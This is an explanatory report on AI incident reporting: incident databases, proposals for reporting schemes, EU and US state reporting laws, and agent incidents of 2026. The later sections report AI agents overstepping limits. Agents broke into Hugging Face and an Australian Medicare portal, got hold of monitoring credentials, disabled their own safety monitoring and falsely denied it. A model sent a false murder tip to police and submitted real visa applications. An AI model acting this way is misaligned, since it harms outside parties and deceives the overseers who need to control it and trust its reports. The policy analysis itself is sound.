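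The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which companies may not disclose. It also works when most harm goes unreported, provided people are equally likely to report each kind of problem. But a high ratio doesn't prove Chatbot A is dangerous. The chatbot might attract more people already in crisis, or a well-publicised lawsuit might have encouraged families to report it.

Irrelevant reports can also hide a danger. If 600 people complained about Chatbot A's subscription prices, self-harm would account for 30 of its 800 reports, or 3.75%. The ratio would fall to about 1.9, just below the usual threshold, even though the self-harm cases had not changed.

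An entry can count towards such a ratio only if it names the product. Incident 1558 couldn't be included, because the law firm's tool is unknown.

### Proposals for reporting AI harms and flaws

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should set up adverse event reporting systems for AI, like those for drugs and aviation. Officials know less about AI systems than the companies do, and reports would let them learn of harms they had not predicted. Reporting would also cost less to start than licensing or regular audits, which matters to agencies with little money. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024, when Anthropic could draw on a $4 billion investment from Amazon.

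One proposal would require reports of only a narrow set of severe events at first, and accept voluntary reports of lesser harms. Existing channels would handle the reports they can, so a fault in an AI-enabled medical device would go to the FDA. Officials would revise the definitions as they saw what people reported. The proposal draws on 21 studies of older schemes and a comparison of 11 systems. This evidence shows that such reporting is feasible in other fields, but nobody has yet tested this design on AI.

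Wei and Heim add that a scheme should collect reports from many kinds of people. For pesticides, US authorities draw on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories, because no single group sees all the harm. Knowledge about AI is also scattered. In the benefits case, Marta, the office and the firm each have part of it.

A second proposal deals with flaws that outsiders find before anyone is hurt. Longpre and colleagues (2025) note in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that a flaw in one model may affect others. A researcher who finds a prompt that makes a chatbot reveal private data may tell its developer, but other companies whose models have the same weakness might never hear about it. Some researchers stay silent because they fear losing their accounts or being sued.

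Longpre and colleagues propose a standard report for flaws in AI systems. Companies would run programmes that accept these reports and protect researchers who follow agreed rules, and a centre would pass the reports to every affected developer. Software security has worked this way for decades. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the early internet in 1988, the US government helped set up a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate the response to security flaws.

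Sharing details can also help attackers, so the centre would have to decide who learns what and when. Software companies usually get a deadline to fix a flaw before it becomes public. Setting that deadline is harder for AI, because retraining may not remove the flaw and the developer can't update private copies of a model that people have downloaded.

Any reporting scheme for AI would also need to decide what counts as one event. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users wrongly, and the AI Incident Database records this as one incident. It records two incidents for two delivery robots that crashed into bus shelters in Chicago, two days apart. Both choices are reasonable for an archive, but the number of incidents is a poor measure of the amount of harm. A scheme could also record how many people each event affected, though reporters often won't know.

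Attribution is harder still because Marta doesn't know that software was involved, whereas a patient can usually read a drug's name on its packet. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) suggests linking incident reports to public registers of the AI systems that governments use. If the benefits office had registered its system, an official investigating Marta's complaint could identify the firm and look for similar complaints in other cities. Turri also recommends a confidential channel for engineers, who may know the cause when the affected person doesn't.

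Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that a broad duty to report could overwhelm officials with poor-quality reports, which is the main reason they would start with severe events. The scheme may therefore miss a fault that causes many small harms, such as one stopped payment in each of 4,000 households. Voluntary reports could reveal the pattern, but only if enough of those households recognised that software might be responsible and someone had time to read their reports.

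### Have the databases changed any products or rules?

Researchers, officials and journalists use these databases. For example, the 2026 *World Disasters Report* included results from the MIT tracker. Examples of products or rules that changed because of an entry are much harder to find.

The AI Incident Database records many changes that followed incidents. The Chinese city of Zhuzhou suspended a robotaxi service after one of its cars hit two pedestrians, and the robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall after one of its cars drove into a smoke-covered fire scene. But in these cases officials and companies were responding to the events rather than to the database. Sullivan & Cromwell had apologised weeks before the database listed its case as Incident 1558. To demonstrate that a database had an effect, someone would need to show that a company or regulator learned of a problem from it and acted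 as a result, or that similar incidents became rarer afterwards.

Wei and Heim say the independent databases lack support from industry and government, and often lack the details needed to prevent similar incidents. Most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society. By contrast, a US directory of dam failures draws on federal programmes and on dam engineers, who can explain what went wrong and use what they learn.

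Better information might not have prevented the errors in the bankruptcy motion. Lawyers had known about invented citations since at least 2023, and Sullivan & Cromwell already had policies on using AI and checking citations, which it admitted its staff hadn't followed. The RotaShield reports led to action because they reached officials who could order a study and advise doctors to stop using the vaccine. The editors of the AI Incident Database have no such powers and can't require a law firm to name the tool it used.

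## What must be reported by law, to whom and how fast?

Governments can require companies to report incidents and fine those that don't, but few do so for AI. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no US federal incident-reporting law aimed at developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless the behaviour also exposes personal data, hurts consumers, affects investors or falls under industry-specific rules. The EU and some US states require some reporting, mostly for the largest models.

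### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in hiring, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Article 72 requires the developer of such a system (called the "provider" in the Act) to have a plan for monitoring it, and to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 requires the developer to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product safety rules) in the country where it happened.

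An incident is serious if the system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The developer must report as soon as it finds a likely link between its system and the harm, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a breach of EU law that harms people across several countries. The developer may file an incomplete report first, as long as it supplies the rest later. It must also investigate, but until it has told the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A developer that wants to fix a fault quickly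 therefore needs to keep a copy of the faulty version.

Deployers must also report serious incidents. If the city in the benefits case were in the EU, the office would have to tell the firm immediately about any serious incident it identified, and then tell the authority. It is arguable whether Marta's stopped payment would count as a serious incident, because it would have to breach obligations that protect fundamental rights.

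Each EU country sets its own penalties, but the AI Act caps fines for breaches of a developer's main duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act doesn't require anyone to publish incident reports.

Article 73 has had little effect so far because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but earlier that year the European Parliament and the EU's governments agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts. Developers are unlikely to file reports under Article 73 before those dates.

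### The largest models in the EU

Article 55 sets a separate duty for developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. These developers must track serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the postponement doesn't affect it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

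"Without undue delay" is vague, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models replaces it with numbers. The code is voluntary. A developer that signs it can use it to show that it complies with the Act, while one that doesn't, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, has to show this some other way. The deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
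- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days. As under Article 73, the reports go to officials, not the public.

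Nothing in the Act's own list of serious outcomes corresponds to the five-day category. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but that the guidance isn't binding. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, but it remains unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach.

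### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

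The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A "catastrophic risk" leads to actual harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person is hurt or killed.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

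A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control.

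This is a high threshold. Only the fourth kind of incident can occur without anyone being hurt or property being destroyed, and it requires deception. California officials said the Hugging Face breach didn't qualify, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

The reports are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, though from 2027 the emergency office must publish an anonymised summary each year. Members of the public can report incidents too. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also regularly send the office a summary of any catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Only these developers can be fined for breaking the law, up to $1 million per violation.

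New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, a shorter deadline than California's. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered more kinds of incident, including a model acting without a user's request and a critical failure of technical controls, as long as the event gave evidence of an increased risk of grave harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the definition of an incident close to California's.

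Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same 72-hour deadline and roughly the same start date. Fischer and Presta conclude that no case of an agent breaking out of its limits has yet clearly met the three states' shared definition.

A developer that operates in many jurisdictions has to follow several of these rules at once. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers the company's incident response under both SB 53 and the EU's code.

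### Data breaches and listed companies

Older laws apply to AI companies like any other business. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules require a company listed in the United States to publicly disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can delay only if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would endanger national security or public safety.

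The SEC's rule covers threats to the listed company's own systems and data. If a developer's agent breaks into another firm's network, that firm is more likely than the developer to have to disclose the break-in.

All 50 states also require companies to tell people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, such as Social Security or bank account numbers. California and New York allow 30 days, while many states only forbid unreasonable delay. Some states require companies to notify a regulator too. Federal law adds duties in healthcare and finance. A hospital, for example, has at most 60 days to tell patients that someone has obtained their records. State attorneys general enforce most of the state laws, and the SEC can seek fines for late or misleading disclosure.

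| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread breaches | National market surveillance authority | Little effect until the high-risk rules apply |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | Without undue delay | EU AI Office | In force |
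| EU Code of Practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | EU AI Office | In force for signatories |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or another authority for the 24-hour report | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | From 1 January 2027 |
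| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same as California | 72 hours | State authorities | From early 2027 |
| SEC rule | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | 4 business days after the company decides it is material | The public | In force |
| State breach laws | Exposure of certain personal data | Varies; 30 days in California and New York | People affected, and in some cases regulators | In force |

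Most of these deadlines start when a company learns something, so a report can be due long after the incident. Suppose an agent enters another firm's system on 1 June. The firm complains on 20 June, and the developer's engineers match the complaint to their own logs on 30 June. If the developer learned of its model's involvement only then, the code's five days would end on 5 July, more than a month after the event. This gives companies that monitor their agents poorly more time to report.

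### The federal guidance on control incidents

In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, guidance on misbehaving AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also suit deployers.

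The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write "advanced AI". *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) describes it as the administration's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The guidance defines an SI agent as a system that can interact with an environment, receive information and act on its own towards a goal, typically a generative model plus software that gives it tools. The agent doesn't have to be smarter than a person.

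An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise limits its operator has set, explicitly or implicitly. These limits may define the agent's task or keep it under human oversight. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming one.

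These definitions differ from the OECD's, which depend on harm. If an agent escapes its test environment but harms nobody, the OECD would call the event a hazard at most, while the US agencies would call it an incident.

The word "uninstructed" excludes some serious events. If an attacker hides text in a web page telling an agent to steal files, and the agent obeys, the agencies treat the theft as instructed because the attacker directed it. Such a theft is usually a cybersecurity incident. Some control incidents, such as an agent moving a robot arm or making a payment without permission, have nothing to do with computer security.

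The guidance lists ten practices in five stages:

1. **Prepare:** build technical controls, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
2. **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and check and secure the monitors themselves.
3. **Respond:** collect, keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the undesired activity.
4. **Recover:** verify and strengthen containment before the agents resume work.
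5. **Report:** coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The advice on preparation is that developers should give an agent access only to what its task needs and, where possible, let it reach only an approved list of sites through a gateway they monitor. They should build a way to stop it quickly and assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the developer's security. They should also agree in advance how to score an incident's severity, hold drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report that an agent has reached them. This channel would help the firm in the example above, which might otherwise not know whom to tell.

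All ten practices are voluntary. In May 2026, more than 400 people at a NIST workshop discussed how organisations handle such incidents. According to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST now plans to update its general guidelines on responding to cyber incidents and to clarify which duties fall on developers, deployers and users.

### What the White House has asked for

The White House has used firmer language than the agencies, but no law backs it. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a four-point safety plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Duball described the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

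On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications through the department's real website during testing. The next day Anthropic disclosed several incidents to the White House's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, which responded with a statement to the whole industry. The task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair the harm, cooperate with law enforcement and prevent a recurrence, and that this was "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) published the full text in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* and noted that it set out no penalties or means of enforcement. The statement also cites no statute and doesn't define an incident.

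At the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October, Emil Michael, a senior defence official, took charge of designing a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards). The meeting also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that participants discussed no new laws or rules. The agencies' guidance came out the next day. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that these steps may matter more than the visa applications that prompted them, and that a shared factual record would make AI harms easier to deal with.

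In November the task force discussed whether companies that report should get some protection from legal consequences, but accounts differ on whether this would protect the victims of attacks or the AI companies responsible. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes an effort to let operators of critical infrastructure report attacks on them without fear. LeMagIT's *IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026) describes leniency for AI companies whose models carry out the attacks. Constantin's *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (2026) reports that the US law that supports the sharing of cyber threat information was due to expire in December.

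The signatories accepted their first deadlines on 3 December. By the end of that month, each is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the five commitments sets a deadline for reporting an incident.

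One bill in Congress would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Merken and Scarcella reported in September that its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal, in the Senate, would impose a duty of care and let the commerce secretary seek evidence that companies are taking precautions. Until such a bill passes, the Federal Trade Commission may be the most useful federal enforcer, because it can pursue a company that misleads the public by concealing known dangers. But this power doesn't give companies a deadline for reporting those dangers.

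### An agent enters another company's system

Whether an event must be reported can depend heavily on the definitions, as two invented examples show. In the first, a large developer that has signed the EU's code is testing an agent on a research task. The agent finds an accountancy firm's login page, guesses the password, looks through a list of file names and leaves. It damages nothing and sees no personal data.

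California's law wouldn't require a report, because nobody is hurt, property losses are nowhere near $1 billion, and the agent hasn't deceived its developer. From January, New York's and Illinois's laws very probably wouldn't require one either. If the agent had also falsified its logs to hide the visit from the developer's monitors, that might count as the fourth kind of critical safety incident, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

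EU law is less clear. Article 73 doesn't apply, because a research agent isn't normally a high-risk system. Article 55 does cover the developer, but none of the four serious outcomes has occurred. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, so the developer would have five days to report the intrusion if it was serious. A cautious company would report it, but one that didn't want to could argue that looking at a list of file names isn't serious. The AI Office's investigation of OpenAI may show how far the office accepts such arguments.

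The general US laws probably wouldn't apply either. State breach laws apply only when personal data is exposed, and an intrusion that caused no damage is unlikely to be material to investors. If the agent had opened a payroll file, the accountancy firm might have had to notify the people listed in it, even though the developer's agent was at fault.

Under the federal guidance, by contrast, the break-in is plainly a control incident, because the agent took a significant action nobody had asked for and crossed a limit the operator had at least implied. If the agent had tried three passwords and failed, the event would probably be a near miss. Either way, the developer can ignore the guidance without penalty. The White House's demand for immediate disclosure would also cover the break-in, but it has no stated penalty either.

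### A chatbot contributes to one death

In the second event, a man in crisis talks to a popular chatbot for several weeks. It gradually stops encouraging him to seek help, and he takes his own life. His family finds the conversations and sends them to the developer, which has also signed the EU's code.

The EU's rules for large models apply most clearly here. The Act lists death as a serious outcome, the model need only have contributed indirectly, and the code sets a 10-day limit for reporting it. That period would probably start with the family's message, which first gave the developer reason to suspect its model was involved. Article 73 sets the same limit for a death, but it covers high-risk systems, and a general chatbot usually isn't one, so it would probably not apply even after the postponement ends.

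California's SB 53 would not require the developer to report the death. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, nobody has stolen the model's weights, and a chatbot that gives harmful answers in an ordinary conversation hasn't obviously escaped its developer's control. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois define these incidents in much the same way, so they probably wouldn't require a report either.

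From July 2027, a separate California law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require operators to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The figure would include conversations in which these referrals worked as a safeguard, but not the death of a user who received no referral.

The breach laws and the SEC's incident rule don't apply, since no one has broken into anything. The death isn't a control incident under the federal guidance either, because the chatbot only answered messages and took no unauthorised action. The White House's demand, read literally, covers any incident involving a company's model and "any and all harm". But the task force wrote it in response to the unauthorised use of computer systems, and a developer could reasonably doubt that it extends to conversations.

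Even the EU's duty becomes less reliable if a small company built the chatbot on a large developer's model. Article 55 binds the model's developer, but the family would naturally write to the company whose name is on the app. To address this, signatories to the code agree to tell the businesses that build on their models how to report serious incidents. If the small company doesn't pass on the family's message, the model's developer may never learn of the death, and its 10-day deadline for reporting it would not start.

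## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about detection and disclosure?

Most reporting deadlines start only when a company learns what its system has done, which sometimes took months in 2026. The AI company Hugging Face noticed when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, but the targets in three other cases did not notice what was happening. OpenAI's agents also broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. One Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder, and another filed visa applications on the US State Department's real website.

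### Four incidents and their dates

| Incident | When it happened | Who detected it | When the developer told the affected party | When the public learnt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 9–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its own role on 20 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Medicare portal breach | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
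| False murder tip | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Anthropic, in late September | 8 October | 9 October |

The Medicare dates are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in, so some accounts give the delay before OpenAI's warning as 84 days instead of 83.

| Incident | First action to developer's discovery | Discovery to telling the affected party | First action to public disclosure |
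|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 days | Same day | 7 days (12 for OpenAI's role) |
| Medicare portal breach | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | 97 days |
| False murder tip | 72 days | 9 days | 83 days |
| Visa applications, counted from the first | About 4 to 5 months | About 1 to 2 weeks | 131 to 161 days |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's agents took about 17,600 actions against it, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). But they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face contained the attack, reported it to law enforcement and announced it publicly without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies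 say*.

OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 19 July it began investigating a break-in on its internal systems, and the next day it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials that OpenAI staff had found during the investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised only then that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

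OpenAI found the Medicare breach after the one at Hugging Face led it to search its records of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. An agent assigned to research medical spending had tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broken into the Medicare statistics site and taken both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or personal information. These details come from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

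In Philadelphia, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it remembered seeing someone near the scene who matched the description. The tip went to spam and never reached a homicide investigator, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

The visa applications began with a practice copy of a government form. Hoefer describes how, when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. All 20 applications were incomplete, and the State Department processed none of them.

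### Testing, internal use and release

None of the four incidents involved a customer's agent. The Hugging Face breach happened during cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) reports that most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Medicare breach happened in a training or evaluation run, and the visa applications in a test.

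The false tip is the closest of the four incidents to deployment. Anthropic had already released Haiku 4.5 to the public and was using it internally to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, not to test whether it would mislead the police.

Here, tests meant to find dangers before a model's release affected the public directly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly concluded from Anthropic's earlier cybersecurity incidents that the weak point was the settings where companies deliberately run models without their usual safeguards. Anthropic now requires outside testing partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without those safeguards.

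The four cases can't show how often customers' agents do similar things, because the developers found them by looking at training, tests and internal use. Developers could keep complete records there, but they see less of what customers' agents do.

### Why did detection take so long?

Some of the actions looked ordinary, since police forces expect tips from strangers and the State Department expects visa applications. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that only compared the model's actions with that list could easily have missed the tip. To catch it, the monitor would have had to detect that the model was claiming to have witnessed something.

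The Hugging Face breach is harder to excuse, because thousands of failed intrusion attempts don't look like ordinary work. Axios reported that OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks earlier. The agents also read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for a cybersecurity monitoring tool. A developer can't safely rely on a monitor if the agent it watches can get the monitor's credentials.

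The developers found the Medicare breach and the false tip by searching old records, though late, and could do so only because they had kept those records. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, its investigators would have had no June logs to examine in August.

### From discovery to disclosure

OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but didn't tell Australia until 10 September. The company said it had wanted to complete its investigation and then give the agencies a detailed account, but acknowledged that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

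The warning then took several more days to reach people who could act on it. OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, but the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email. Services Australia first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September, although the email had offered a briefing.

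Anthropic acted faster once it found the tip, telling Philadelphia police nine days later. The police still called the delay of "two months" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, and the full period was closer to three months.

A shorter reporting deadline would have helped less than these complaints suggest. Anthropic called the police 81 days after the false tip, but 72 of those days had passed before it knew about the tip. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before discovery. Even if both companies had reported on the day of discovery, the police would have waited ten weeks and Services Australia up to nearly eight.

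The public learned which organisations were affected mostly from those organisations, not from the developers. Hugging Face announced its own breach. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the Medicare breach in a speech at the United Nations, according to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip and the sensitive form but omits the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement the same day, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026), and a State Department official gave Curi and colleagues the number of visa applications.

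Anthropic considers the cases in that report much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents, and says their real-world effects were minimal. That seems fair for applications that nobody processed and a tip that nobody read. But the outcome depended partly on luck, because if the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted investigators' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person.

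### Why did California and the EU treat the same breach differently?

The Hugging Face breach hurt nobody and caused no catastrophe, so only the deception clause in California's SB 53 could have required a report. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents coordinated on a secret message board. Whether that amounts to deceiving OpenAI is debatable, and the clause also requires that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. California officials said the breach fell below the law's threshold.

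OpenAI notified the EU. The voluntary code it follows there requires companies to report a serious cyberattack even when nobody is hurt. If the five-day reporting period began when OpenAI recognised its role on 20 July, it ended on 25 July.

The EU's lower threshold gets an incident reported to officials, but much less happens next than after a plane crash. GovAI points out that the EU's rules don't require an outside investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry. Another company with the same weakness in its test environment might learn about it only from the news.

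### OpenAI's other cases

OpenAI's agents had misbehaved before the Hugging Face breach. Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026) that the company had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June. On 20 October OpenAI described two more recent cases. Agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied having done so. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that OpenAI thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

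Outsiders found some incidents before OpenAI disclosed them. Hugging Face detected the one that affected it, and Merken and Scarcella reported in mid-September that researchers outside OpenAI had identified others that allegedly involved OpenAI-linked agents. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, companies that agents had breached and government evaluators. The public learned nothing about them from mandatory reports to regulators, which are mostly confidential.

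A published series of cases is useful because other developers can check their own systems for the same problems. It is weak evidence of how common those problems are, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish.

In its September assessment of the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic said it would set clear criteria for what it reports and when. Outsiders could then at least ask why a particular case was missing, although the company would still be judging itself.

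### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 policy brief for GovAI argues that reporting rules in the EU and the US states don't reliably get incidents reported, investigated or used to improve safety. It makes seven recommendations, and the year's incidents illustrate most of them:

1. **Include near misses in mandatory reporting.** The visa applications and the false tip did little damage, so a rule that depends on serious harm would miss both.
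2. **Cover training, evaluation and internal use.** All four incidents happened there.
3. **Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.** METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the earlier warning signs and what the agents did inside OpenAI's systems on 19 July.
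4. **Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.** Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was.
5. **Specify which data developers must keep.** Investigators can't reconstruct an agent's actions without logs.
6. **Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports.**
7. **Require plans to fix failures.** Officials would check that developers had made the changes, and the lessons would go to the whole industry.

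Better tracing would probably speed up detection the most. If an agent's web traffic had identified its developer, Services Australia or the police could have complained directly to the right company, provided they noticed something odd. Wider reporting duties apply only after somebody has found the incident.

The duty to report near misses would be the hardest to design. Agents run billions of times, and many attempt small things they shouldn't. Reporting every attempt would overwhelm officials, but if developers chose which to report, they might leave out the embarrassing ones. A regulator could ask for individual reports when an agent reaches a real outside system, and for totals of everything else. Under that rule, each of the four incidents would have needed its own report.

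### Should a candid report protect the company that files it?

A good incident report explains what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer notes that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want the same information to establish what the company knew and when. OpenAI has already faced this problem, as Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement before OpenAI came forward, and an AI safety group later sued OpenAI over the breach. Merken and Scarcella write that US prosecutors could also use existing fraud and computer crime laws by arguing that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed its system's misconduct.

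Supporters of a safe harbour want to limit the legal penalties for companies that report promptly and candidly. Without one, a company's lawyers may advise engineers to write down as little as possible. The incidents of 2026 lend this argument some support, because in three of the four the affected organisation did not know that anything had happened. If Anthropic had not disclosed the false tip, the police would probably never have found out about it. Governments that rely on companies to report such incidents need to give them a reason to do so.

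One argument against protection is that a developer's report may be a victim's only way to prove what happened, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Protection could also let a careless company avoid a penalty by reporting something its victim was about to make public. And companies have disclosed a good deal without protection. OpenAI published its cases and Anthropic published its report even though both could be sued over them. But those disclosures mostly concerned minor harm, so they don't show that a company would be as open about a death.

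There is also little direct evidence that fear of lawsuits caused the delays. OpenAI said it waited to tell Australia because it wanted to finish its investigation. A safe harbour wouldn't have changed that unless it had set a deadline.

Aviation separates learning from mistakes and punishing them, but still does both. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, normally can't use a pilot's confidential report to NASA against the pilot, but it can still investigate and find from other evidence that the pilot broke a rule. It then waives the fine or licence suspension if the pilot meets certain conditions, including having reported the mistake within ten days of when they noticed it or should have noticed it.

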